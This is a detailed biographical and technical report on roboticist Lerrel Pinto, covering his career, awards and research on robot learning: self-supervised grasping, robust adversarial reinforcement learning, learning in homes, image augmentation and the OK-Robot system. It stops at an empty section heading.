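# Lerrel Pinto: career and research in robot learning

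## Pinto's posts, honours and the problem he works on

Lerrel Pinto is a computer scientist who works on robot learning, in which a robot acquires a skill from data or practice instead of having each movement programmed by hand, as in older methods. He spent most of his career at universities, later as an assistant professor at New York University (NYU), and moved to Meta in May 2026, when it bought a start-up he had co-founded. He is mostly interested in robots for the home. In MIT Technology Review's profile *Lerrel Pinto*, he spoke of machines that do chores and help with elder care or rehabilitation. Homes are difficult for robots because kitchens have different cups and people move the tables. A programmer cannot foresee all of these differences, so the robot has to learn, which takes data. Pinto's work, from his first grasping experiments to his companies, addresses the question of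 where that data should come from.

### Posts

| Dates | Place | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Before Carnegie Mellon | Indian Institute of Technology Guwahati | BTech in mechanical engineering |
| By 2015, to August 2019 | Carnegie Mellon University | MS and PhD in robotics; doctoral supervisor Abhinav Gupta |
| 2019 to 2020 | University of California, Berkeley | Postdoc with Pieter Abbeel |
| From September 2020 | New York University | Assistant professor |
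| Sold March 2026 | Fauna Robotics | Co-founder |
| Sold May 2026 | Assured Robot Intelligence | Co-founder, with Xiaolong Wang |
| From May 2026 | Meta | Meta Superintelligence Labs, a research division |

CIFAR (the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research) lists his degrees in its profile *Lerrel Pinto*, and the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's brochure *Awards Ceremony* (2024) lists his Berkeley post. NYU appointed him jointly in computer science and data science, according to NYU Courant's *Welcome to 2020-2021 New Faculty Members*. His university and company work overlapped. When he lectured at Rutgers in February 2026, Rutgers Bloustein School's *Guest Speaker Lerrel Pinto* (2026) described him as both an NYU professor and co-founder of Assured Robot Intelligence.

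Large companies bought both startups within a few months. Amazon bought Fauna, which made humanoid robots, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta acquires robot software startup Assured Robot Intelligence* (2026). Meta closed its purchase of Assured Robot Intelligence on 1 May for an undisclosed sum, and Bloomberg Government's *Meta Acquires Robotics AI Company to Help Build Humanoid Tech* (2026) reports that both founders are joining Meta with their team.

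### Why robot data is scarce

Language models and image classifiers learned largely from text and photographs that were already on the internet. Almost all of that material was made for other purposes, and a program can copy it for almost nothing. There is no comparable store of data for robots. To find out whether a gripper that closes on the rim of a cup at a certain angle will hold it, a robot has to try the grasp and lift the cup. Each attempt takes time, wears the machine and occasionally breaks a cup.

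Pinto wrote in his doctoral thesis that robotics had no data on the scale used in other fields. Computer vision had made its great advance with 1 to 10 million labelled images, and machine translation with 100 million word pairs.

In *Supersizing Self-supervision*, Pinto and Gupta (2015) logged about 50,000 grasp attempts in 700 robot hours. At that pace, a million attempts, the bottom of the thesis's range for images, would take nearly 14,000 hours. Their robot worked eight to ten hours a day, so one machine would need about four or five years, and ten times as long to reach the top of the range. A laboratory can run several robots at once, but it has to buy and maintain them.

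Another way to get more data is to merge the datasets laboratories already have. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) pooled 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, covering 22 types of robot. The merged dataset held somewhat more than a million trajectories, each a record of a robot's movements and camera images during one attempt at a task. It took a good part of the field working together to reach this total, which was at the low end of the range Pinto's thesis had given for vision. Vision datasets had grown since then, and O'Neill and colleagues put the benchmark ones at 5 to 18 million items and those for language at 1.5 to 4.5 billion.

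These counts allow only a rough comparison. One trajectory contains many camera images, but those images look much alike, and most of the skills in the pooled set are variations on picking things up and putting them down. O'Neill and colleagues concluded that even the largest robot collections were a fraction of the size and diversity of the vision and language sets, and the lack of diversity may matter as much as the lack of size.

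Robot data also transfers poorly from one machine to another, because a recorded movement is specific to a particular arm and camera, whereas a photograph of a cup is equally useful to any vision system. O'Neill and colleagues reduced every movement to seven numbers: three for the position of the end of the arm, three for its orientation and one for the opening of the gripper. They did not align the robots' coordinate systems or settle whether the numbers stood for positions or speeds, so the same seven numbers can produce quite different motions on two machines. Even so, several robots did better with the pooled data than with their own alone, which is decent evidence that sharing eases the shortage, though a million trajectories did not end it. In his 2026 Rutgers lecture, "Robot Data is Not Enough Data", Pinto still described robot data as expensive, slow and narrow.

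### How a robot can learn to pick up a cup

Suppose a robot arm with a camera and a two-fingered gripper has to pick up a cup from the table in front of it. Training has to produce a *policy*, the learned rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. The policies that O'Neill and colleagues trained take in recent camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the cup", and output seven numbers that specify the next movement. The arm moves, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats until the arm lifts the cup or the cup falls to the floor.

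Engineers can try to do without learning by fitting a three-dimensional model to the cup and calculating from its geometry where the fingers should go. Pinto and Gupta objected that fitting such a model is extremely difficult and that geometry leaves out how the cup's mass is distributed, which can determine whether a grip holds.

It is also not enough to have people mark on photographs where the robot should grip an object. People tend to mark a cup's handle because they know what handles are for, though a gripper could hold the cup in several other places. Since nobody marks every place that would work, an unmarked spot cannot be counted as a bad one, and the robot gets some good examples but hardly any reliable bad ones.

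*Self-supervised data collection* gets round this by having the robot try actions and label the outcomes itself. The robot closes its gripper somewhere on the cup, lifts, and checks a force sensor. It records a success if there is something between its fingers and a failure if not. The method takes a lot of robot time, though, and only works where a sensor can detect the outcome. The force sensor can't detect whether the coffee has stayed in the cup, for example.

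*Reinforcement learning* means training a policy by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. The designer might give one point for a lifted cup and none for anything else, and training makes the movements that earned points more likely. This can overlap with self-supervised collection, since the force sensor's reading can serve as the reward, but self-supervision refers to where the labels come from and reinforcement learning to how the policy improves. Pinto and Gupta, for example, used their robot's self-labelled attempts to train an ordinary image classifier, which predicted whether a grasp at a given spot and angle would succeed. Reinforcement learning can be difficult in practice because an untrained robot may almost never lift the cup, leaving the policy with little reward to learn from.

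In *imitation learning* the policy learns to copy demonstrations. A person might pick up the cup by controlling the robot remotely (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera images and the arm's movements at each instant. The policy then learns to make similar movements when it receives similar images. The robot avoids thousands of failed attempts this way, but a person has to spend time on every demonstration. Demonstrations also miss some situations. If the cup never tipped over in any of them, the policy has no example of how to recover when it does.

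Whichever method produced the policy, Pinto mostly cares about *generalisation*, meaning how well it works with objects, homes or physical conditions absent from its training. A robot that always lifts the same white cup from the same table may have learned little beyond that cup and table. Testing its generalisation would mean trying a glass mug, a cluttered worktop or a full cup. The number of examples is therefore an incomplete measure of a dataset. Ten thousand attempts on one cup may prepare a robot for a new kitchen less well than a thousand attempts on a hundred different objects.

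### Honours

Three of Pinto's awards were for named projects, and their titles reflect a shift in where he looked for data. Amazon Science's profile *Lerrel Pinto* lists two Amazon Research Awards. The 2020 award was for "Learning to manipulate deformable objects through robust simulations", which means practising on things like cloth inside a computer model. The 2021 award was for "Visual imitation in the wild through decoupled representation learning", which means imitation from images outside the laboratory. The grants are modest, each supporting one or two graduate students or postdocs for a year, according to NYU Courant's *Lerrel Pinto awarded an Amazon Research Award*.

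The third was the CAREER award, the US National Science Foundation's (NSF) most prestigious award for junior faculty. Pinto received it in 2024 for "Synesthetic Teaching of Dexterous Robots through Multi-Sensory Fusion of Vision, Touch, and Vibration". According to NYU Courant's *Lerrel Pinto Receives NSF CAREER Award* (2024), the aim is to teach multi-fingered robots by combining those senses, for use in places such as homes and factories.

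In 2023 the Packard Foundation chose Pinto as one of that year's 20 Packard Fellows in science and engineering, each of whom received $875,000 over five years to spend as they liked. Only 50 universities may nominate candidates, and each may nominate two. In February 2025, CILVR, NYU's group for machine learning, vision and robotics, announced that he had received a Sloan Research Fellowship. He is also a Fellow of CIFAR's programme Learning in Machines & Brains. CIFAR gives no starting year, but he held the fellowship by the time of the Rutgers lecture in February 2026.

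Pinto has also received honours for past work. MIT Technology Review put him on its list of 35 Innovators Under 35 in 2023. Samsung (2025) named him one of its three AI Researchers of the Year, along with Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto and Rose Yu of the University of California San Diego.

In 2024, Pinto was one of five recipients of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's Early Academic Career Award in Robotics and Automation. His citation was "For pioneering contributions in self-supervised robot learning". Candidates must be less than seven years past their highest degree, and winners receive $1,000, a plaque and a certificate. Abbeel, Pinto's postdoctoral supervisor, received the award in 2012. CIFAR lists it as the "IEEE RAL Early Career Award", although RAL normally stands for *Robotics and Automation Letters*, a journal, and NYU's biography *Lerrel Pinto* shortens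 it to "RAS Early Career". Both versions omit the word "Academic", which distinguishes the award from the society's separate early-career award for people in government and industry.

### Paper prizes

According to NYU's biography, Pinto's work has also won best paper awards at three conferences. Two of these were prizes for student papers, and his share in the three papers varied a good deal.

| Conference | Prize | Paper | Authors |
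|---|---|---|---|
| ICRA 2016 | Best Student Paper | *Supersizing Self-supervision* | Pinto and Gupta |
| RSS 2023 | Best Student Paper | *Teach a Robot to FISH* | Siddhant Haldar, Jyothish Pari, Anant Rai and Pinto |
| ICRA 2024 | Best Conference Paper, one of two winners | *Open X-Embodiment* | More than 270 people |

ICRA is the IEEE International Conference on Robotics and Automation, and RSS is Robotics: Science and Systems. The first of the two prizes is marked on Pinto's own list of publications, NYU's *About Joining My Group*. CILVR at NYU announced the four winners of the second but didn't name their paper. This report identifies it as *Teach a Robot to FISH* because CIFAR's list of Pinto's publications credits that paper, from that year's conference, to the same four people.

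The 2024 prize is the easiest to misread, because it honours a collaboration across much of the field and is not Pinto's in the way that the 2016 prize was. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *RAS Congratulates the Honorees at the ICRA 2024 Awards Ceremony* (2024) lists him about halfway down the authors, who also include Abbeel and Wang. The list is alphabetical by first name, so it doesn't show who did what.

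The 2016 work has also been somewhat overstated. MIT Technology Review credited Pinto with creating the "world's largest robotics data set at the time" by running robots "24/7 without human supervision". Pinto and Gupta claimed only "one of the largest robot datasets for the task of grasping", which allows for larger grasping datasets and larger datasets for other tasks. Theirs was about 40 times the size of earlier trial-and-error collections, and the biggest set of hand-labelled grasping images at the time had only about a thousand pictures. They raised the possibility of running a robot around the clock, but in the experiment the robot ran for eight to ten hours a day, and a person switched it on and put the objects on the table.

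## Carnegie Mellon, to 2019: robots that label their own data

Pinto's doctoral work began with the most direct solution to the shortage of robot data, which was to put a robot at a table and have it produce its own. His supervisor, Abhinav Gupta, co-wrote every study of Pinto's described here. In 2015 they mainly wanted more attempts, but by 2018 they cared more about where a robot made its attempts than how many it made.

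### Grasping, 2015

*Supersizing Self-supervision* used a Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, at a white table strewn with objects. Each trial began with a picture from a camera on the robot's head. Software subtracted the plain background to find the regions that contained objects, then picked one region at random. The arm moved to 25 cm above it. The program then chose a random point in the region and a random gripper angle, and the gripper came straight down, closed, and rose 20 cm. The force sensor's reading determined whether the attempt was labelled a success or a failure.

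The gripper always came straight down, so three numbers described a grasp: two for the point on the table and one for the angle. Pinto and Gupta trained a network to score candidate grasps rather than output a single best one, because most objects have several good grasps. The network took a small square of the image around a candidate point and made 18 separate yes-or-no predictions about whether a grasp there would work, one for each gripper angle from 0 to 170 degrees in steps of ten. The angles needed separate predictions because a gripper can close across the width of a pen but not along its length. Each trial tested only one angle, so training corrected only the output for that angle. To pick something up, the robot scored many squares at all 18 angles and tried a grasp with a high score.

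Of 40,287 random grasp attempts, 3,245 succeeded, or 8.05%. Pinto and Gupta trained the network on these attempts and then used it to choose the next ones. For each new attempt, the network scored 800 squares, and the robot picked one at random with a preference for high scores. Of the 7,307 attempts chosen this way, 38.41% succeeded. Pinto and Gupta added the new attempts to the training set with triple weight and repeated the cycle. Some of the most useful examples were grasps that the network had rated highly but that failed. About 2,000 attempts from this stage improved the network more than 20,000 random ones had. A further 2,973 attempts on objects reserved for testing brought the total to 50,567.

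The 38.41% success rate is from data collection, when the robot was still partly exploring. In the final tests, it lifted new objects 66% of the time and training objects in new positions 73% of the time. The small gap suggests that the network had learned something about shapes in general and had not just memorised its training objects.

The network's accuracy at predicting grasps rose clearly up to about 20,000 examples and only slightly after that, so more than half of the robot's work made little difference. The network's early layers came from AlexNet, an image classifier trained on ordinary labelled photographs, and starting from those layers raised accuracy from 64.6% to 76.9%. Retraining the network on grasps attempted using its own predictions then added less than three points.

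### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, 2017

Researchers at Google responded to the same shortage by running between 6 and 14 robot arms in parallel, collecting 800,000 grasps. In *Supervision via Competition* (2016), Pinto, Davidson and Gupta looked for better labels instead, because a force sensor registers a success even when the object is about to slip out. They added an adversary, a second network rewarded when the grasping network failed, which tried to break the grip after each successful grasp. It could shake the arm in one of 15 ways or use Baxter's other arm to snatch the object in one of 36. The more likely the adversary was to dislodge an object, the lower the training label for that grasp.

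They tested each network on ten new objects, with ten tries per object. Success was 68% without an adversary, 80% after training against shaking, and 82% after training against snatching as well. The network without an adversary had learned from more grasps, 56,000, so the gain did not come from extra data. The gain was uneven across objects. Successes with a hand tool fell from ten to six, and the rise from 80% to 82% came entirely from a toy turtle.

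*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea in simulation. A simulator can produce any amount of practice, but its friction and masses are never quite right, and a policy that depends on them may fail on a real robot. A designer could vary these properties during training but can't list everything that might differ. Pinto and his co-authors argued that an error in the physics acts like an extra force. For instance, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect is like a push against the direction of motion. A policy that withstands well-chosen pushes should therefore also withstand the wrong friction, and an adversary can learn which pushes to apply.

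Call the robot's policy $\mu$ and the adversary's policy $\nu$. At every step both receive the same information and both act. The robot's policy earns a reward $r$ and the adversary earns $-r$. If $R(\mu,\nu)$ is the total reward that the robot's policy can expect over an attempt, the objective is

$$\max_{\mu}\,\min_{\nu}\; R(\mu,\nu)$$

The inner part finds, for a given robot policy, the adversary that leaves it with the least reward. The outer part picks the robot policy that earns the most reward against its worst adversary. This problem can't be solved exactly for robots with continuous movements, so training alternates between the robot and the adversary. The computer holds the adversary fixed, runs the simulation many times and updates the robot's policy to increase its reward. Then it holds the robot's policy fixed and updates the adversary. Both have to keep learning, because a robot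 trained against a fixed adversary could learn to counter only that adversary. The designer also limits the adversary's force. A limit of zero makes this ordinary reinforcement learning. If the limit is too high, the robot can never succeed and has nothing to learn from.

Their simplest task used a pendulum, a pole hinged to the top of a cart. The policy pushes the cart left or right along a track to keep the pole upright, while the adversary pushes on the middle of the pole. Suppose that for each moment the pole stays up, the policy earns a point and the adversary loses one. The adversary then does better the sooner the pole falls. At first its pushes are more or less random, and the policy learns to balance the pole despite them. Then the adversary trains, which strengthens whichever pushes brought the pole down early.

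The pushes the adversary learned make sense to a human observer. When the cart was still and the pole was leaning, the adversary pushed the pole further in that direction. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, it pushed the pole in the direction of travel. The cart then had to go even faster to get back under the pole, and could run off the end of the track. A push the other way would have been easier to handle, since the cart would only have had to slow down. In the next round, the policy trained against these pushes.

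Pinto and colleagues used five simulated tasks: the pendulum and four simple jointed bodies that run, swim, hop or walk. For each task they trained 50 policies from different random starting points. They then changed the body's mass or the ground's friction and measured how much reward the policies still earned. Policies trained with an adversary performed better than those trained without one as conditions moved further from those in training. This is the best evidence for the idea, because the adversary had only applied forces and had never changed mass or friction.

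They also claimed that the method beat ordinary training when nothing disturbed the robot. On average over the 50 runs it did, on all four of the harder tasks. The best single policy from each method gives a more mixed picture:

| Task | Best policy, ordinary training | Best policy, with adversary |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 | 1000 |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
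| Hopper | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker2d | 5418 | 5854 |

The adversary raised the best score by 7 or 8% on two tasks and lowered it by about 1% on two others, the hopper and the swimmer, so the better average on those two must come from fewer bad runs. That is still useful, since on a hard task like walking only a small fraction of runs produce a stable policy. But every test took place in the simulator, so the study does not show that the policies work on a real robot, and making them do so was a large part of the reason for the method.

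Later researchers found that the adversary can learn too fast. In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Hu and Başar applied the alternating loop to a system simple enough to analyse exactly. In one of their examples, the starting controller works well without an adversary, shrinking any deviation to 63% of its size at each step. They held it fixed, as the method requires, while the adversary trained. The adversary's pushes grew until the deviation increased at every step, and after that the controller could no longer learn. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) write in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that systems that are hard to stabilise are especially prone to this, because learning to destabilise them is easier than learning to keep them stable.

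A single adversary may also be too predictable. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that learns to walk in a wind that always comes from the north. The robot braces against that wind and may become unstable when it drops. In the paper's hopper tests, which varied mass and friction, policies scored an average of 1182 when trained without an adversary, 1094 with one and 2039 with three.

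These numbers do not refute the 2017 results. Vinitsky and colleagues suspected that the difference arose because their adversary altered the robot's motor commands, whereas Pinto's pushed on chosen parts of its body. On a second set of hopper tests, training against one adversary nearly doubled the score, from 472 to 913. The group also had ties to Pinto. Abbeel was a co-author, and they thanked Pinto for helping them reproduce his method.

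In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) raised the separate problem that preparing for the worst case can make a policy too cautious. If the adversary can create conditions no real helicopter would meet, the controller gives up performance in ordinary flight to prepare for them.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, propose one remedy, which scores the adversary by the penalty it causes divided by the square of the force it uses. Doubling a push raises its score only if the penalty more than quadruples, so the adversary has less reason to go to extremes. They tested this on a simulated double pendulum, with one pole on top of another, under a steady sideways force. The pendulum fell in 8% of attempts with their policies, compared with 54 to 100% for the other methods they tested, including Pinto's. On the single pendulum,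 the new method had no clear advantage, and Pinto's had a somewhat lower average penalty under the strongest force. The remedy seems to matter most where a fall is hard to recover from. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, instead weaken the adversary whenever a simulated walker is already close to falling, on the grounds that the walker learns little from being knocked down repeatedly.

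### Robot learning in homes, 2018

Another possible explanation for the levelling-off after 20,000 grasps was that all the data came from much the same scene. *Robot Learning in Homes* (Gupta, Murali and colleagues, 2018), with Pinto as one of four equal contributors, argued that laboratory data could hardly be called real-world data, because objects in homes rarely sit on a plain white table. The team wanted to collect grasps in people's homes.

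A Baxter costs more than $20,000 and is too big for most living rooms. The team built robots for under $3,000 each by putting a small, cheap arm on a wheeled base and adding a camera and a laptop. They scattered objects in six homes and let the robots drive around an area two metres wide, trying to pick them up. This gave them about 28,000 grasps, a little over half the 2015 total.

Cheap motors are inaccurate, which can make the labels wrong. If the computer sends the gripper to the handle of a mug but it closes on the rim and holds, the computer records a successful grasp at the handle. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second network to estimate where the gripper had gone. Its inputs were a picture of the whole scene, the intended position in that picture and the robot's ID number, since each robot has its own errors. It spread its estimate over nine positions, the intended one and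 the eight around it.

The system then combined the two networks' outputs. In a simplified case with two positions, suppose the second network gives a 70% chance that the gripper reached the handle and a 30% chance that it landed on the rim. The grasp network gives a 20% chance of success at the handle and 90% at the rim. The combined prediction is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9, or a 41% chance of success. Nobody had measured where the grippers actually went, so both networks had to learn from the success labels alone. The team trained the grasp network by itself first, because otherwise the second network predicted the same position whatever its input.

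The main test used 20 new objects, each in four orientations, in three homes the robots had not seen. The policy trained on home data succeeded in 62.08% of its grasps, compared with 18.33% for one trained on the 2015 laboratory data. The paper describes this as an improvement of 43.7%, but the difference is 43.7 percentage points, and the home policy's success rate was more than three times as high.

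This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the home data, because the laboratory grasps came from a Baxter, with a different arm and camera, and the network trained on them had no correction for position errors. A fairer comparison uses grasps that the cheap robots made in a laboratory. With the same pair of networks, training on those grasps gave 56.1% accuracy at predicting which grasps would work in homes, and training on home grasps gave 73.0%. Predicting whether a grasp will work is easier than carrying it out, but the robot and the method are the same in both cases, so most of the 17-point gap should come from the data.

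The home data also worked well outside homes. A network trained on it reached 75.2% accuracy on the old Baxter grasps, close to the 76.9% of a network trained on Baxter grasps. The team then tried a third robot, an industrial Sawyer arm, in their laboratory. The policy trained on home data succeeded 77.5% of the time, or 56.25% without the second network, while the one trained on the 2015 data succeeded only 1.25% of the time. This suggests the 2015 network depended heavily on its own robot and camera. The original test could not have revealed this because it used new objects but the same robot.

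Pinto came back to homes at NYU, where he was a co-author of Shafiullah, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *On Bringing Robots Home*.

### The thesis, 2019

*Data Centric Robot Learning*, the thesis Pinto defended on 16 August 2019, describes three challenges in getting data for robots. First, each example has to happen on a physical machine, so he had robots collect and label data themselves, both in grasping and in flying past obstacles. Robots are also slow, so he tried to get more out of each example by using adversaries, networks that share what they learn across tasks, and training that starts on easier problems. Finally, some data is hard to collect on a real robot, so he used simulation, which he had already worked on with Abbeel and researchers at OpenAI.

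Gupta chaired the committee. Its other members were Christopher Atkeson, Martial Hebert, Siddhartha Srinivasa of the University of Washington, and Abbeel.

The third challenge changed between the thesis proposal and the defence. According to Carnegie Mellon's notice of the proposal, it was originally the price of industrial robots, which the homes study addressed with cheap ones. By the defence, the homes study had become an example of self-supervised collection, and simulation had replaced it under the third challenge. Pinto's view of simulation was not entirely settled. In a talk at Carnegie Mellon in February 2019, six months before the defence, Pinto had grouped most simulated data with laboratory data, as neither diverse nor drawn from the real world.

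## Berkeley and NYU, 2019 to 2024: learning from less data and working in homes

Pinto first worked with Pieter Abbeel, who later supervised his postdoctoral work, while still a doctoral student. They wrote *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* with three researchers at OpenAI (Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017). The paper describes a policy trained in simulation from camera images alone, while a second network, the critic, scored its actions using the exact position of every object, which the simulator supplied. The robot needed only the policy after training, so it did not need those exact positions. The policy picked up and pushed a block with a real arm without any real-world training data.

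During his postdoc at Berkeley, Pinto worked on getting more training out of each image a robot records. For *Visual Imitation Made Easy* (2020), which he wrote with Abbeel, Gupta and others, he also began using cheap hand-held tools to record demonstrations without a robot. His later work in homes built on these tools.

### Altering the images, 2020

If a camera shifts slightly, every pixel in its image may change although the right action stays almost the same. A policy that learns from images by trial and error needs a lot of experience to discover this. In *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (2020), Laskin, Lee and colleagues, including Pinto and Abbeel, produced some of that experience artificially by altering images they already had.

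In the simplest version, a simulated robot practises while the computer stores the images, the action, the reward and the images that followed at each moment. Each training step draws a random batch of these records. Before the network receives them, the program alters the images, for example by cropping an 84-by-84-pixel patch from a random place in a 100-by-100 image. Each input is a short stack of consecutive frames, which lets the network work out speeds. The program crops all the frames in a stack at the same place, because otherwise a stationary robot would appear to jump, but it picks a new place for each stack. The actions, rewards and learning algorithm stay the same.

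Laskin and colleagues tried ten alterations, including rotating the image, blacking out a patch and changing the colours. On a simulated walking task, random cropping worked best by a wide margin. Cropping both hides the edges of the image and shifts the robot within it, so they tested the two effects separately. The benefit came from shifting the whole image inside a blank frame that was slightly larger, sometimes by only two pixels, while hiding the edges made little difference. They also mapped which parts of the image the network responded to. When trained on unaltered images, it responded mainly to the robot's front knee, and when trained with cropping, it responded to the outline of the whole body.

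The main tests used six simulated tasks, such as running and catching a ball in a cup, each with a maximum score of 1000. Averaged over the six tasks, the scores were:

| Method | After 100,000 steps | After 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm, unaltered images | 152 | 218 |
| CURL, the closest rival | 560 | 847 |
| Standard algorithm, altered images | 717 | 898 |
| Standard algorithm, exact positions and speeds | 774 | 902 |

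The altered images gave the best score of any image-based method on all six tasks, at both stages. CURL, by three of the same authors, had also altered its images but added a second training objective, recognising two altered copies as the same picture. Dropping that objective improved the scores, so most of the benefit probably came from the alterations. Ilya Kostrikov, Denis Yarats and Rob Fergus, an NYU professor, independently arrived at random cropping at about the same time.

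The right alteration depends on the task. In the video game BigFish, training on 100 levels with cropped images raised the score on new levels from 1.9 to 5.4. Training on 200 levels with unaltered images gave a score of 4.3. Cropping did not help in Jumper, where new levels have new layouts. Altering images can teach a network to ignore the robot's place in the frame, but it does not add new layouts or physics to the training data. All the tests were in simulation, and Laskin and colleagues acknowledged that reinforcement learning was still far from practical for complex problems on real robots.

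Researchers have kept using the idea. The benchmark *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024) includes the method, but with greyscale images and shuffled colour channels instead of cropping. In *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026), Cui, Rayyan and colleagues in Pinto's group mirrored their images and the recorded movements together, which helped a policy handle cabinet doors that open to either side.

### The NYU lab and its collaborators

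At NYU, Pinto belonged to the CILVR group and ran his own lab, GRAIL, whose stated goal was to get robots to "generalize and adapt in the messy world we live in". NYU's page on Pinto lists the lab's interests as learning from large amounts of data, finding useful ways to represent sensor data, modelling behaviour, adapting to new situations by reinforcement learning, and building affordable open-source robots.

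His main partners on home robots were Nur Muhammad "Mahi" Shafiullah, an NYU student, and Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the machine-learning software PyTorch who was then at Meta. Shafiullah co-led the first of the NYU home studies and helped supervise the next. By 2026 he had moved to Berkeley and Chintala was affiliated with NYU, and both were still writing papers with Pinto.

Siddhant Haldar worked with Pinto on imitation, including a 2025 paper that replaced full camera images with keypoints, a small set of tracked points on objects. Irmak Guzey worked with him and Chintala on dexterous, multi-fingered hands. Pinto and Yann LeCun, another CILVR professor, worked on world models, networks that predict how a scene will change after each action. In *DINO-WM* (2024), a planner uses such a model to find actions that should lead to the scene in a goal picture. It can plan different movements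 from the same starting view when given different goal pictures, without further training. Pinto also wrote two papers with Xiaolong Wang, later his co-founder, on adapting policies to conditions that differ from their training, both for the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

### On Bringing Robots Home, 2023

In the 2018 homes study, robots collected their own grasping data. Five years later, Pinto and his colleagues had people demonstrate each task, because a robot that learns by trial and error in someone's kitchen may damage it. Shafiullah and colleagues built a tool called the Stick from a $25 reacher-grabber, some 3D-printed parts and an iPhone. A person uses it to open a drawer or pick up a hat while the phone records colour images, depth and its own position 30 times a second. The team put a matching phone mount and gripper tips on their robot, a one-armed,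 wheeled machine called the Stretch, made by Hello Robot. The two grippers look the same in the phone's images, so a demonstration with the Stick can train the robot directly.

Volunteers took the Stick into 22 New York homes and recorded 5,620 demonstrations, 13 hours in all. The team cared more about the variety of places than the number of demonstrations. Their data covered 216 scenes, whereas Google's RT-1 dataset had 130,000 demonstrations from three scenes. They trained a vision network on the images but not the recorded movements. Policies built on it succeeded at least 23% more often than policies built on vision networks trained on much larger sets of internet images.

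To teach the robot a task in a new home, a person gave 24 demonstrations from slightly different starting positions. This took about five minutes, including an average of 91 seconds of recorded movement. The computer then adjusted the vision network and trained a small policy on top of it, and the robot was ready about half an hour after the first demonstration.

Over about 30 days, the team tried 109 tasks in ten homes not included in the original dataset, with ten attempts at each task. The robot succeeded in 81% of attempts, and at least half the time on 102 of the tasks. It closed air fryers every time. It succeeded 56% of the time on tasks where it had to pick something up and place it while turning the gripper in several directions.

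The 81% success rate measures how quickly the robot can be taught more than how well its skills carry over. Each policy was tested in the home where its demonstrations were recorded, usually on the same object, and each new task took another half-hour. Recording the demonstrations also took some skill. Two novices each recorded data for two tasks, and the policies from their first tasks succeeded 10% and 0% of the time, compared with 70% and 90% for their second tasks. A little practice seems to be enough, although two people are a very small sample.

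Some of the failures would have been hard to find in a laboratory. The robot failed all ten attempts to open an air fryer whose shiny handle interfered with the depth sensor and reflected the person during the demonstrations but the robot during the test. It also failed all ten attempts to move an object between two shelves that looked the same, because its policy used only the current image, which did not show whether the robot had just picked the object up or was about to put it down. When the team put a red book on the second shelf as a landmark, the robot succeeded seven times. Longer tasks were also difficult. In the team's laboratory, the robot managed to put a muffin in a toaster oven and close the door in only one of ten attempts.

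*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a study by the company Physical Intelligence, did away with the half-hour of teaching and extended the tasks from seconds to minutes. Its robots cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not been trained in, for 10 to 15 minutes at a time. The model first predicts the next step, such as picking up a plate, and then the movements for it. It learned from about 400 hours of data from mobile robots working in homes, roughly thirty times as much as the Stick had recorded. But 97.6% of the examples in its first stage of training came from other sources, including other kinds of robot and images and text from the web. Black and colleagues found that this outside material was essential for working in new homes.

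### OK-Robot, 2024

Another way to avoid teaching the robot in each home is to combine models that other people have already trained. Liu, Orru and colleagues (2024) did this in *OK-Robot*, using the same Stretch robot and training nothing themselves. The robot's only job was to pick up an object a person named and drop it somewhere else, such as in a bin.

First, someone films the room with an iPhone, which takes less than a minute. A vision model finds the objects in the video, and a second model, CLIP, turns each one into a list of numbers. CLIP was trained on matching images and text, so it gives similar numbers to a picture of a cup and the word "cup". The computer stores these numbers in a three-dimensional map of the room. When a person asks for the cup, the computer finds the place whose numbers best match the word, and the robot drives there. AnyGrasp, a ready-made grasping model,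 then proposes grips from a new camera image, and a third vision model rules out those that aren't on the cup.

In ten homes, the system completed 58.5% of its tasks, compared with 33% for the winner of a 2023 competition on a similar problem. After the team tidied up and removed objects that were ambiguous or particularly hard to hold, the rate rose to 82.4%.

Liu and colleagues recorded where each attempt failed. Across all attempts, including those after tidying, the most common causes were finding the wrong object on the map (9.3%), a poor grip from AnyGrasp (8.0%) and hardware problems (7.5%). Small changes in wording could also make a request fail, as when "grey eye glass box" failed but "grey eyeglass box" worked. Flat objects such as books and chocolate bars were hard to lift off a surface, and the robot got poor depth readings from transparent objects. Tidying reduced failures in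 finding objects from 15% to 4%, and failures in picking them up from 25% to 13%.

The design also lets errors accumulate. If finding, grasping and dropping each work 80% of the time and fail independently, all three will work in only about 51% of attempts (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). OK-Robot had no way to detect a failure and try again. It needed much less preparation in a new home than the Stick and could handle objects nobody had demonstrated, but it could not open a drawer or a door, which still required data on how the robot should move.

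The map was fixed, so the robot would look for a cup where it had been during filming. In *DynaMem*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) had the robot build its own map and keep it up to date. If the camera sees the wall behind a cup's mapped position, the program deletes the cup from the map. The robot can also report that it hasn't found something, whereas the earlier system always went to the closest match. It succeeded 70% of the time with objects that people moved between requests, compared with 30% for a system with a fixed map. The test was small, with ten requests in each of three rooms.

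In 2026, Cui and colleagues tested AnyGrasp, the ready-made grasping model, on a Stretch robot with 25 objects, and it succeeded 46.7% of the time. Their own policy, trained on human demonstrations, picked up the same objects 83.2% of the time.

### Robot Utility Models, 2024

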